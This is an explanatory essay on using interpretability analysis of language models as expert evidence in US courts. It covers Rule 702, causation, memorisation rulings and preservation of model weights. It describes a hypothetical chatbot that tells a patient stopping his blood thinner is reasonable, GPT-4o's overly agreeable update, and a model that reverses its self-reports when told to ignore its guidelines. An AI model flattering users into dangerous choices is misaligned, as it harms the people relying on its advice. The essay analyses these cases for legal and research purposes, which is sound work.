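# Interpretability Analysis of AI Models as Expert Evidence in Court

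## What is inside a model, and what an expert witness may say about it

Interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside an AI model produce its behaviour. Most of the people who do it are researchers who want to understand, monitor or control models. Lawyers now have a reason to be interested too, because people are suing over what chatbots have written, and the two sides may disagree about why a chatbot wrote what it did. An expert who could answer that question by examining the model would help one side's case. Whether a US federal court would let the jury hear the answer depends mainly on Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony.

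The suits rest on familiar legal claims. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, lists strict products liability, negligence and wrongful death among them. In one case, *Raine*, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

In a hypothetical case, a man takes a prescribed blood thinner to lower his risk of a stroke. Over several evenings he tells a company's chatbot that the drug makes him tired, that he feels fine and that he wants to stop taking it. The chatbot replies that he knows his own body best and that stopping is a reasonable choice. He stops, has a stroke and dies, and his family sues the company in federal court. Neither side disputes the transcript, but the family says the company trained the model to agree with its users,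 while the company says the man's own prompts produced the answer.

Both are claims about what caused the answer, and the transcript alone proves neither. They could also both be true, because a model with a strong tendency to agree would give this answer precisely when it received prompts like these.

### From text to the next token

A language model works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A token is a short string, often a common word and sometimes a fragment of a rare one. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token. These lists are the first activations, the temporary numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular input.

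The activations then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer has two steps. One step, called attention, moves information between positions in the text, so that the activations at the word "stop" can come to reflect the words "blood thinner" from three messages earlier. The other step changes the activations at each position separately. How a layer changes the activations depends on its weights, which are fixed numbers set by training. Every user of the same version of a model gets the same weights, but the activations are computed anew for each conversation.

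After the last layer, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only three tokens could follow the words "You could": "stop" with a score of 2, "ask" with a score of 1 and "wait" with a score of 0. Their probabilities come out at about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the token after that.

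The random draw matters for testimony. With the numbers above, the same weights and the same conversation would lead to "ask" about one time in four, and the rest of the reply might then have been entirely different. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a paper on how to judge explanations of AI models, confines such explanations to the network itself and leaves out the sampling method. An expert who keeps to that definition can try to explain why "stop" was probable, but cannot fully explain why it came up that evening, because that was partly luck.

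### Why having every weight does not settle the question

If the company hands over all the weights, the family's expert can rerun the conversation and record every activation. She then has a complete record of the arithmetic, many billions of multiplications and additions for a single reply, but none of the numbers is labeled "agree with the user".

With ordinary software, she could read the source code, which a programmer wrote for a purpose. Nobody wrote the corresponding part of a language model. Developers design the training process, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by more than two dozen researchers. So the family cannot simply put the company's engineers on the stand and ask them how the model arrived at its answer. The engineers can describe the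 training, but to explain the answer they would need the same methods as everyone else.

Guessing from behaviour is also risky, because networks often get their results in ways a person would not. A January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues cites image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. It also cites a small model that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A person would just add and carry, but the model used a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a quantity down into waves, and researchers worked this out only in retrospect. The obvious parts of a network also don't correspond neatly to ideas a jury would recognise. The review reports that single neurons tend to respond to several different things and that a whole layer is too coarse a unit to study.

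*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a successful explanation of how a model that receives the sequence "ABABA" comes to predict "B". Researchers traced the prediction partly to attention heads, the small units that carry out the attention step. Some of these heads locate an earlier "A", and others pick up the token that came after it. This causal explanation is famous in the field, but it is incomplete. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that, on a stricter definition, one would still have to explain how the model identifies the input as a repeating pair and how it gets from the earlier "B" to predicting "B" now. The man's conversation, which ran over several evenings, was far longer than this five-letter sequence.

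Full access does not guarantee agreement between analysts either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount a case in which two research teams analysed the same algorithmic task and explained the same model in ways that both seemed valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. In court, those teams could be opposing experts, each with a respectable paper. More recent work has not resolved this problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept that researchers can now identify neurons, features (patterns of activation that analysts take to stand for one concept) and circuits associated with a behaviour. They see the difficulty in moving from those observations to a claim about mechanism, the step that a court would also care about.

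Analysts have several tools for attempting that step. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. Attribution estimates how much each part of the input, or each training example, contributed to an output. In circuit analysis, analysts look for a set of connected components that carries out one behaviour. They usually test a candidate set by intervention, which means changing an activation while holding the input fixed to see whether the output changes.

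Experts may call any of this "mechanistic" interpretability, but a lawyer should not read too much into the word. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use it in four ways. The narrowest requires a causal claim, while a broader one covers any description of a model's internals.

A simpler approach is to ask the chatbot why it answered as it did, and it will reply fluently. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a philosophical paper on machine self-report, argues that the input and output text cannot show that such a reply depends on the internal state it describes. To show that, an analyst would have to identify the state independently of the model's reports, then intervene on it while keeping the prompt fixed. According to the paper, results of this kind are only beginning to appear. Until someone produces one for the model in question, the chatbot's explanation is itself an output that needs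 to be explained.

### What separates an expert from an ordinary witness

Under Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an ordinary witness may testify only about matters she knows personally. Rule 701 allows her to give opinions only if they are based on her own perception, help the jury and do not draw on specialised knowledge. The man's daughter can say that she saw the chatbot's reply on his phone. An engineer at the company can say which training runs she started and when. Neither may tell the jury, as an ordinary witness, what the model's activations show about its tendency to agree.

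An expert need not have witnessed anything, because Rule 703 permits her to base an opinion on facts that other people have made known to her. Some of those facts may themselves be inadmissible, so long as experts in her field would reasonably rely on them. She can therefore analyse a conversation that took place months before anyone hired her. But if the other side objects, the judge must examine her testimony before the jury hears it. She must also qualify as an expert through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", any one of which can be enough.

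Testimony *about* a model's internals differs from testimony that an expert prepared *with* a model, which has so far attracted more attention. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (September 2026) describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to those rules, thinks Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach her conclusion. Its proposed Rule 707 covers AI output that a party offers without an expert, and in May 2026 the committee held that proposal back for more study. Whether or not Rule 707 is adopted, Rule 702 applies to an interpretability witness because she is giving an expert opinion. If she used a second model to help label what she found in the first, the judge can examine that too.

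### The four requirements of Rule 702

The current version of the rule took effect on 1 December 2023. A qualified expert may testify if the proponent, meaning the party that offers her testimony, "demonstrates to the court that it is more likely than not that":

- (a) her specialised knowledge "will help the trier of fact" (the jury, or the judge in a trial without one) to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
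- (b) her testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data";
- (c) she reached it through "reliable principles and methods"; and
- (d) her opinion "reflects a reliable application of the principles and methods" to the case at hand.

An expert can meet some of these requirements and fail another. If the family's expert has an excellent method but has run it on only six conversations, her testimony is vulnerable under (b). If the method has a good record on small research models but she has done nothing to show that it works on the company's much larger model, her testimony is vulnerable under (d).

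"More likely than not" means better than even odds. It is the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases, which lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. The family must meet this standard on each requirement that the company challenges, but it does not have to convince the judge that its expert is right. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual on science for federal judges, says that qualified experts with reliable methods can reasonably disagree, and that a judge may admit testimony from both. The jury then chooses between them. If the company raises no objection, the judge need not make any findings under the rule.

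The proponent already bore this burden before 2023, but many federal courts had been misapplying it. They admitted testimony based on thin data, or on a doubtful application of a sound method, because they treated those problems as matters for the jury to weigh. The amendment wrote the burden into the text of the rule to stop this.

It also reworded requirement (d). The old text required that "the expert has reliably applied" the principles and methods, while the new text applies the test to the opinion itself, as a handout from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces shows. The drafters were worried about experts who use a sound method but claim more than it supports. The National Academies give the example of a witness who testified to the precise location of a defendant's phone, when the technology could place it only within a general area. An interpretability expert risks the same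 error if she measures a model's general tendency to agree and then tells the jury that this tendency caused a particular reply.

### *Daubert* and *Frye*

Rule 702 does not define "reliable". For that, judges turn to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1993. The plaintiffs there claimed that Bendectin, a drug against nausea in pregnancy, had caused birth defects, and the dispute was over their experts' methods. The Court gave trial judges five factors to consider:

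1. whether anyone has tested the theory or technique, or could test it;
2. whether it has been through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential error rate, meaning how often it gives a wrong answer;
4. whether there are standards and controls for its use, and whether someone maintains them;
5. how widely the relevant scientific community accepts it.

No factor on the list is decisive, and a judge may consider others. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about an expert on tyre failure, the Court held that the judge's duty to check reliability extends to every kind of expert testimony. A witness therefore cannot avoid scrutiny by describing her work as engineering rather than science, though some interpretability researchers might well prefer that description.

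Before *Daubert*, most courts used the test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision in which a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Under *Frye*, a judge could largely rely on whether scientists in the field accepted a technique. *Daubert* requires judges to evaluate the science themselves, and Chief Justice Rehnquist complained in dissent that the majority was asking them to become "amateur scientists". Federal courts still consider general acceptance, as the fifth factor on the list.

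State courts follow their own rules. Most states have adopted Rule 702 or a modified form of it, according to a January 2023 guide from the Expert Institute, a company that serves lawyers who need expert witnesses. Some still use *Frye*, so a party in state court should check the state's current rule before choosing a method. In a *Frye* state, disagreement among interpretability researchers about what counts as a good explanation could do more damage than in federal court.

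### No published ruling as of December 2026

Searches of the web, news coverage and research papers on 6 December 2026 found no published ruling on expert testimony based on probes or circuits in a language model. The searches did not cover court docket databases, so an unreported order could exist. The family's expert and the company's expert would therefore both be arguing from the general rules, without a known ruling on their methods.

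The closest live disputes are in copyright cases in California, and they concern what models output when prompted. In July 2026 the litigation news service Mealey's reported, in *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026), that the defendants in the Mosaic copyright litigation were challenging a proposed witness on whether an AI model had memorised works. They said he had put the question to ChatGPT and parroted its answer. In August Mealey's reported, in *Authors* (2026), that a proposed class of authors had filed a defence of an expert who relied on a language model for his testing. They told the judge that he easily cleared what they called a low bar for admissibility. Both reports describe the parties' arguments but no ruling, and neither mentions evidence from a model's weights or activations.

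## Turning a legal question into a question about the model

The family's complaint will allege negligence and a defective product. An expert cannot find either of these in a network, so before anyone runs an experiment, she and the lawyers have to agree on which fact about the model would help prove which part of the case. Rule 702(a) also requires her testimony to help the jury with a fact in dispute, so the court could exclude even flawless work if it answers the wrong question.

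### Five claims an expert might make

| Claim about the model | What the expert might tell the jury | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| It held certain information | "While the model processed his last message, its activations carried the information that he wanted to stop." | A probe that reads this accurately, with checks that it is not just reacting to particular words |
| It used that information | "That information made the model more likely to call stopping reasonable." | An intervention that changes the information inside the model, with the conversation held fixed, and so changes the reply |
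| A named mechanism accounts for the output | "These components picked up his wish and raised the scores of words that agreed with it." | A circuit, tests of how much of the effect it explains, and grounds for rejecting rival explanations |
| It has a disposition | "When users say they want to stop a prescribed medicine, this model usually agrees." | Results from many varied conversations within a stated range, with a rate and a margin of error |
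| It had knowledge or intent | "The model knew that stopping was dangerous and meant to please him anyway." | A legal definition that can apply to a model, and evidence for each part of it |

A model can hold information without using it. A probe might well read the man's approximate age from the activations, but that would not show that his age affected the advice. The family would most like to prove that the model carried information about the risk of a stroke, and it probably did, since nearly any large model can explain what blood thinners are for. But if that information had no effect on the reply, the family can say only that the chatbot could have warned him and didn't, not that it weighed the danger and went ahead.

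Naming a mechanism is even more ambitious, because an expert can show that a reply depends on some information without knowing how the network processed it. She should probably name one only if the case requires it, and many cases won't.

Disposition does not fit neatly on this scale. An expert can establish a disposition without examining the model's internals, by running thousands of conversations and counting how often the behavior occurs. She can also trace a mechanism in one conversation and learn nothing about whether it operates in the next. A claim about disposition is broader because it covers conversations that nobody has tested.

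### Dependence in a computation and causation in law

If the expert shows that the reply depended on a particular set of components, that is a causal finding about the model's arithmetic, but tort law is concerned with conduct. Courts usually decide causation in fact by considering whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had acted properly, which is called the but-for test. To pass it, the family must show that the company's training gave the model its tendency to agree, that the tendency produced this reply, that the reply persuaded the man to stop and that stopping caused the stroke.

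An interpretability expert can help connect the tendency to the reply, and perhaps the training to the tendency. A doctor has to testify about what caused the stroke. The man's daughter may be a better witness to his decision than any technical expert. If he had already told her he was going to stop, the company has a good defense to the whole case, however well the expert understands the model. Even if the family proves every link, it must also establish proximate cause, which means showing that this harm was among the risks that made the conduct wrongful, and measuring activations doesn't help with that.

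The expert's experiment also differs from the but-for test, which compares what the company did with what it should have done, such as training the model with less reward for agreement. She compares the model with the same model after altering some of its activations by hand. The closest thing to a direct test is to compare versions of the model from before and after the disputed training stage.

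*Who Put the I in AI?* gives an example of this on another subject, using OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. After training on example dialogues, the model claimed some form of inner life in 25.2% of its replies to plain questions. After the next stage, which used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it did so in 12.4%. The family's expert could run the same comparison for agreement with users if the company kept the earlier versions.

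#### When dependence falls short of "more likely than not"

A real causal effect may still be too small to win. In the earlier example with three possible next words, "stop" had a score of 2 and a probability of about 67%. Say the expert switches off the components that favour agreement, and the score of "stop" falls to 1 while the other scores stay put. Its probability drops to about 42%. The components plainly mattered. But did they cause *this* "stop"? With $p_1$ as the probability when they are active and $p_0$ as the probability when they are off, the share of "stop" draws that would have come out differently is

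$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.67 - 0.42}{0.67} \approx 0.37$$

This assumes that switching the components off never turns some other word into "stop". On these figures, the chance that the word would have been different is 37%, which is below the civil standard of proof. To get past 50%, the components would have to more than double the word's probability. Courts have used this arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. In 1995, after *Daubert* had gone back to the court of appeals, the judges wanted evidence that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

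A reply contains many words, so a real analysis would compare whole replies over many runs, with the components on and off. The calculation also misleads when two causes are each enough to produce the result. In the textbook case, two fires meet and burn down a house. The house would still have burned without either one of them, yet the law does not let both fire-starters go free. Similarly, if the model's tendency and the man's insistence were each enough to produce the advice, intervening on the tendency would show no effect, and the company should not be allowed to treat that as proof of innocence.

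#### General and specific causation

The drug cases also divide causation into two questions. The general question is whether a drug can cause a disease at all, and the specific question is whether it caused this patient's disease. For the chatbot, the general question is whether rewarding a model for pleasing users can make it endorse stopping a medicine, and evidence that a model has such a tendency is relevant to that. The specific question is whether the tendency produced the reply the man received, and the expert has to work with his actual conversation to answer it. Six hundred invented conversations about antidepressants would not answer it, though they might show how plausible the family's account is.

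### What each legal element needs

In a **design defect** claim, the main evidence is usually the model's behaviour. The *Raine* plaintiffs rely on what an ordinary customer would expect, and ordinary customers have no expectations about internal components such as attention heads. In many states, the test is instead whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. An expert can test this by giving several hundred conversations about medicines to both the company's model and the proposed alternative, then counting how often each endorses a dangerous choice and how often each fails to give good advice that a patient needed. Interpretability might have suggested the alternative, for example by identifying components to weaken, but the expert still has to judge from its replies whether it is safer.

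The family can also test the company's defence that the man's prompts produced the answer, by giving his messages, word for word, to other companies' chatbots. If most of them warn him to call his doctor, the defence is weak. If they all agree with him, the family has a harder case, and a circuit diagram is unlikely to change that. Examining the model's internals becomes worth the expense when two explanations predict the same replies in every test anyone can run, or when the alleged behaviour depends on a trigger so rare that testing would miss it.

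**What the developer knew** is shown mostly through documents. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), a law article on tracing fault through AI systems to people, collects the precedents. One court admitted a manufacturer's internal study of breast implants as evidence that the manufacturer had notice of the risks. Another relied on the memos in which Ford weighed the costs of a dangerous fuel system. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English judge drew on internal exchanges about watermarks when she considered what the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion knew. A company's own interpretability report could matter here even if the method was unreliable, because the family would offer it to show that the company had a warning.

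Mukherjee and Chang would go further and count the knowledge "embedded" in training data, so that a developer who trains on documents about a risk cannot plead ignorance of it. They concede that courts have not yet worked out the limits of this idea. It seems weak when applied to the blood thinner. Every large model has been trained on medical text that says stopping the drug is dangerous, including models that give excellent advice, so the presence of that fact in the weights does not show that anyone at the company knew its chatbot would ignore it.

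Interpretability may add the most to **discrimination** claims. US employment law forbids an employer to act "because of" traits such as race and sex, and in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) the Supreme Court explained the usual but-for test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. For a model that ranks job applicants, an expert could change the applicant's sex on an otherwise identical application. But clubs, schools and career breaks can also indicate sex, so changing only the name leaves those clues in place, while rewriting the whole CV changes more than sex. Intervening on the model's internal representation of sex could in principle isolate its effect better, if the expert can show that the intervention alters nothing else. A probe alone can't show that sex affected the ranking, since almost any model that reads a CV will hold this information, whether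 or not it uses it. Claims about unequal results between groups start with the results themselves.

### Memorised text, the example already litigated

**Copying** is the element that has already required courts to decide what a model's weights contain. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann supplied much of the vocabulary in *The Files are in the Computer* (2025). In their definition, a model has memorised a text if it is possible to reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that text from the model. Memorisation happens during training. Regurgitation, their term for the model later printing the text, is a symptom of memorisation. They conclude that a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy of that work under copyright law.

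In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) reached a similar conclusion about song lyrics in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over nine songs. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot for them with simple prompts such as "What are the lyrics of this song?", with web search excluded, and the lyrics were clearly recognisable in the replies.

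OpenAI argued that users can provoke such outputs. To prove it, the company wrote a puzzle of thirteen small tasks whose one-word answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the puzzle helped GEMA because it showed how much steering it takes to get lyrics out of a model by other means. They also ruled out chance because the texts were long and complex, and cited Cooper and Grimmelmann on the point.

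LG München I therefore relied on behavioural proof. It compared the model's outputs with the original lyrics and held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, much as a song is fixed in a compressed music file. GEMA did not have to identify a distinct set of data inside the model, and the judges said they did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail. They noted that when the training data is unknown, researchers can instead measure how certain the model is of each next word, because certainty tends to be high for memorised text. Both methods are more reliable than asking a chatbot whether it has memorised something, the approach at issue in the Mosaic dispute.

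The same court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. LG München I (2026) again found copies in the model, this time of six pieces of music, and refused Suno's request for an expert opinion on whether the model stored or memorised them. The judges said that this was partly a legal question and that, on the rest, Suno had not engaged properly with the studies that GEMA submitted or offered a plausible alternative account of how the outputs arose. Suno also argued that its model was too small to store its training data, but GEMA had claimed only that it stored these six works. A defence expert in a similar case would need to explain how the particular outputs arose, rather than only present general facts about neural networks.

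The English High Court decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* a week before the first Munich judgment, and its wording suggests the opposite conclusion. In the passage quoted by Wiggin (2025), the judge said that Stable Diffusion does not store the copyright works and that its weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". But the parties in the two cases disputed different things, so the decisions are not opposite findings on the same evidence. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty did not contend that the model stored its pictures. It argued that the model was an "infringing copy" under the UK statute because making the weights would have infringed copyright. That argument did not require Getty to prove memorisation, and the judge rejected it.

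The courts seem to disagree about how much it matters how a model's weights are described. The English judge reasoned that weights are not copies partly because they consist of learned patterns. LG München I thought it irrelevant whether a model is said to store a text or to reflect patterns, as long as the text can be extracted. Both could be right on the facts, since a model can memorise a famous song and keep nothing recognisable of a stock photograph.

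Neither decision is safe to cite without checking what has happened since. An appeal against the first Munich judgment was pending in April 2026 (Förster, 2026). German scholars are divided over the judgment, and one critic objects that model parameters do not represent any particular work. In London, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025).

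The Munich reasoning leaves room for interpretability evidence in one kind of case. Both GEMA judgments treat a work as copied even if extracting it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. If a company filtered its chatbot's outputs so thoroughly that no prompt produced the lyrics, comparing outputs with the lyrics would find nothing, and the plaintiff would need an expert who could analyze the weights.

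### Knowledge and intent

A model is not a legal person, so no court has to decide whether it is guilty. Its supposed knowledge or intent matters only if some rule makes a person or company legally responsible for it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think the law should not try to find such knowledge or intent. They argue that present AI systems lack intentions in the human sense, and that if liability depended on intention, companies could escape it by delegating to software. They propose that courts apply objective standards, either ascribing an intention based on outward conduct or judging only whether the conduct was reasonable.

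Courts often treat people the same way. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, describes a 1907 case in which an employee demanded a new contract and his boss told him, "go ahead, you're all right". The boss later said he had never meant to renew. The court held the company to what a reasonable listener would have understood. Rane also cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline responsible for false information from its chatbot, without asking what the chatbot had meant. On this approach, the family should ask how a reasonable patient would have taken the advice and whether a reasonable company would have released a model that gave it. They would not need an expert on the model's inner states. The approach does not help with claims that require proof of a person's actual state of mind, such as an allegation that executives knew of the danger.

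Other writers want to measure a proxy for intent. Mukherjee and Chang propose the system's goal-directedness, which they would infer from its reward function or fine-tuning data and trace back to the people who chose them. A reward for evading copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe, whereas "maximize user engagement at all costs" might suggest recklessness or negligence. This is a sensible way to argue about the company's state of mind, but it provides much weaker evidence about the model, since developers choose the reward but a network can learn to earn it in more than one way.

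Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, score the behaviour of the system itself. Evaluators would rate purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence from 0 to 4, then average the ratings. An average of at least 3.0 but below 3.6 puts a system on the second-highest of five levels. They offer the scale as a guide to how much oversight a system needs, and say that nobody has validated it. Even a validated version would be a poor fit for a trial. A jury asked whether the model "knew" that the man might have a stroke would care most about foresight, but a system that showed no sign of anticipating any consequence could still reach the second-highest level. With zero for foresight and full marks on the other four dimensions, it would average 3.2.

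*Who Put the I in AI?* (September 2026) proposes the most demanding test, which applies to a model's self-reports. The test requires identifying the reported state without relying on the reports, then changing that state while keeping the prompt fixed to see whether the report changes accordingly. The paper calls this a condition of "admissibility", but it is a philosopher's standard and does not bind judges.

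An example of what the requirement excludes shows why it is needed. Some researchers built a "consciousness" direction in a model's activations by subtracting its average activity when it denied being conscious from its activity when it claimed to be. Adding that direction made the model claim consciousness more often. According to the paper, this proves only that the researchers had found whatever precedes such claims. An expert in the blood-thinner case could easily make the same mistake. She might compare the model's activity in replies that agree with users and replies that don't, and label the difference "intent to please". Showing that adding it produces more agreement would prove only that she had found a way to make the model agree.

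The family might also want to use an admission by the chatbot. Suppose the daughter asks it why it encouraged her father, and it answers that it told him what he wanted to hear. The paper's experiments show that this answer may be weak evidence, because rewording a question can reverse a model's answer about itself. The finished version of OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 23 of 25 samples when asked, but said it was conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. This was a small model, and a leading commercial one may answer more consistently, but the company's lawyers would only need to find one wording that made their own chatbot retract the admission.

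Meeting the standard is possible in principle. The paper cites a 2025 experiment in which a researcher inserted known concepts into the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and checked whether the models reported them. In the best conditions they did so about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Those concepts were much simpler than a wish to please a patient at the cost of his health. If the family's expert did isolate such a state, and changing it changed the advice, she could tell the jury that the state made the advice more likely. Calling it an intention would add a legal conclusion that her experiment had not tested.

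## Obtaining and preserving the model

The family's expert cannot find and change a state inside the company's model with only a chatbot account. The company holds the weights, logs and training records, and it will not want to give them to the other side's expert. She should know which of them her analysis requires before the family's lawyers ask for anything.

### What each level of access permits

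| Access | What the expert can do | What she still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Rerun the conversation, vary the wording and count how often the model endorses stopping | See what the model computed on the way to a reply |
| Token probabilities | Calculate how likely the actual reply was, and how much each earlier message changed that | Tell which information inside the model made the difference |
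| Activations, read only | Train probes | Show that the model used what the probe found |
| Weights, or software that lets her change activations | Intervene and search for circuits | Say which stage of training produced the tendency |
| Permission to retrain | Test whether further training brings out a behaviour or removes it | Repeat the original training, which would cost far too much |
| Training data and checkpoints (saved earlier versions of the model) | Look for the training examples behind an output, and find the stage at which a tendency appeared | Prove that the reply persuaded the man |

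Token probabilities are more useful than they may look. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

$$P(\text{reply}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ given everything before it. The expert can calculate this in a single run by feeding the actual reply back into the model. With outputs only, she has to generate replies and count. If the model produces a certain sentence once in 10,000 replies, she needs about a million replies to estimate that rate to within roughly 10%. Commercial services often show customers only the few likeliest tokens at each step, or no probabilities at all, so the family may need an order even for this.

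The kinds of access in the table are not strictly ranked from least to most useful. The expert can compare the checkpoints from before and after the disputed training stage just by chatting with them, and that comparison may help the family's case more than the weights of the final model would. But an expert with only chat access can miss things. When Anthropic had teams audit a model with a planted trait, every team found it except the one without the weights.

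### What someone has to save

Nobody records the activations from an ordinary conversation, so the expert has to recompute them from the saved text. She does not have to repeat the random draw, because the saved reply already shows which tokens it picked. This works only if she has the same model and the same input, so the company needs to keep:

- the weights that served the conversation, in the number format the company used on its servers, and the tokenizer that split the text;
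- the full context, which includes the company's hidden instructions to the model, any memories stored from earlier chats, any documents or search results the software added, and any reasoning the model wrote before its visible reply;
- the sampling settings, and the random seed if the software logged it;
- the numerical setup, meaning the hardware, the software versions and the way the server grouped requests;
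- any filter or second model that chose, blocked or edited the reply;
- a hash of every file, and the deployment records that link those files to that evening.

The family's screenshots contain very little of this. The chatbot's memory could matter a great deal for a man who talked to it over several evenings, and the families suing OpenAI cite ChatGPT's "persistent memory" in their complaint.

Sampling settings can change the answer to the legal question. The most important is temperature, a number $T$ by which the software divides every score before converting the scores to probabilities. The earlier example, in which switching off some components cut the probability of "stop" from 67% to 42%, assumed $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$, the same scores give 87% and 47%, and the share of "stop" draws that depended on the components rises from 37% to 46%. The lawyers will dispute this share, and an expert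 who guesses the temperature could misstate it by nine percentage points.

The numerical setup usually matters less. Computers round after each step, so the order of an addition can affect its result. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds first and to 1 if it subtracts first. A busy server may group requests differently from one minute to the next, which changes the order of some sums. The differences are normally tiny, but they can change which of two words with nearly equal scores the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too. An expert can mostly ignore this when analysing the recorded reply, but not when promising to regenerate it word for word in front of a jury.

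A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight would change it. If the company's hash from last year matches the hash of the file it hands over today, the file has not changed since. The match does not prove that the service used this file to answer the man. The family needs deployment records to show that, and they may not exist. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a tutorial on AI records as evidence, notes that engineers decide long before any dispute whether to log the model version or only the fact that the service answered. They may also log just one request in 100, or keep a hash of the prompt instead of its text. These are reasonable ways to run a service, but any of them could leave the expert with nothing to analyse.

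### The retirement of GPT-4o

The closest real cases are the suits over ChatGPT in California. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, joined twelve of them, including *Raine*, into one coordinated proceeding (*Order Re*, 2026). The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents several of the families, says in its *Case Update* that the suits centre on the claim that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was a defective product.

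The families who asked for coordination told the court that all their cases involved the same version of the product. That may be an oversimplification, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times without changing its name. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model excessively agreeable, and withdrew it within days. Someone who used ChatGPT that week was using a model with different weights from the one available a month later. An expert testifying about the model's tendency to agree with users would need to know which version each person had used.

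OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Ten days earlier, the coordination order had paused all the cases and barred discovery motions until the court system assigned a trial judge, although the parties still had to discuss existing discovery disputes. By August the cases had a judge, Ethan Schulman, who approved the plaintiffs' leadership team (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

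Taking a model off a menu does not delete its weights. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said developers could still use the model through its API, the interface for other companies' software. But the API is a poor substitute for the evidence because it lacks ChatGPT's hidden instructions and stored memories, and it may not offer the version that a particular person used.

Web searches in December 2026 found no party that had asked a court to preserve the weights, though the searches did not cover court dockets, and lawyers often make these demands by private letter. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), the group's director called the model's removal an important victory and did not mention keeping a copy. Users in the #keep4o campaign have demanded that OpenAI publish the weights, but so that they can keep using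 the model.

A party must keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even without a court order. The family's lawyers should still write to the company early, naming the weights, checkpoints and deployment records it needs to keep. The company would struggle to argue that keeping them is burdensome. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping every update and checkpoint would take more space, but still very little for a company that trains such models. Anthropic has already published formal commitments to preserve model weights, according to *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, an anonymous page by campaigners for GPT-4o's return.

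### If the evidence is gone

In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence. It applies only if a party had a duty to keep the information and failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the other side cannot restore or replace it through further discovery. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information before telling jurors to presume it was unfavourable or deciding the case against that party.

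Suppose the company deleted the man's version of the model in a routine clean-up. Without proof of intent, the court might still bar the company from relying on its own earlier tests of that version, or let the family tell the jury about the deletion. The company would probably reply that the next version is an adequate replacement. If any record of the old model's behaviour survives, the family's expert could test that claim by checking whether the next version gives similar answers to the same prompts.

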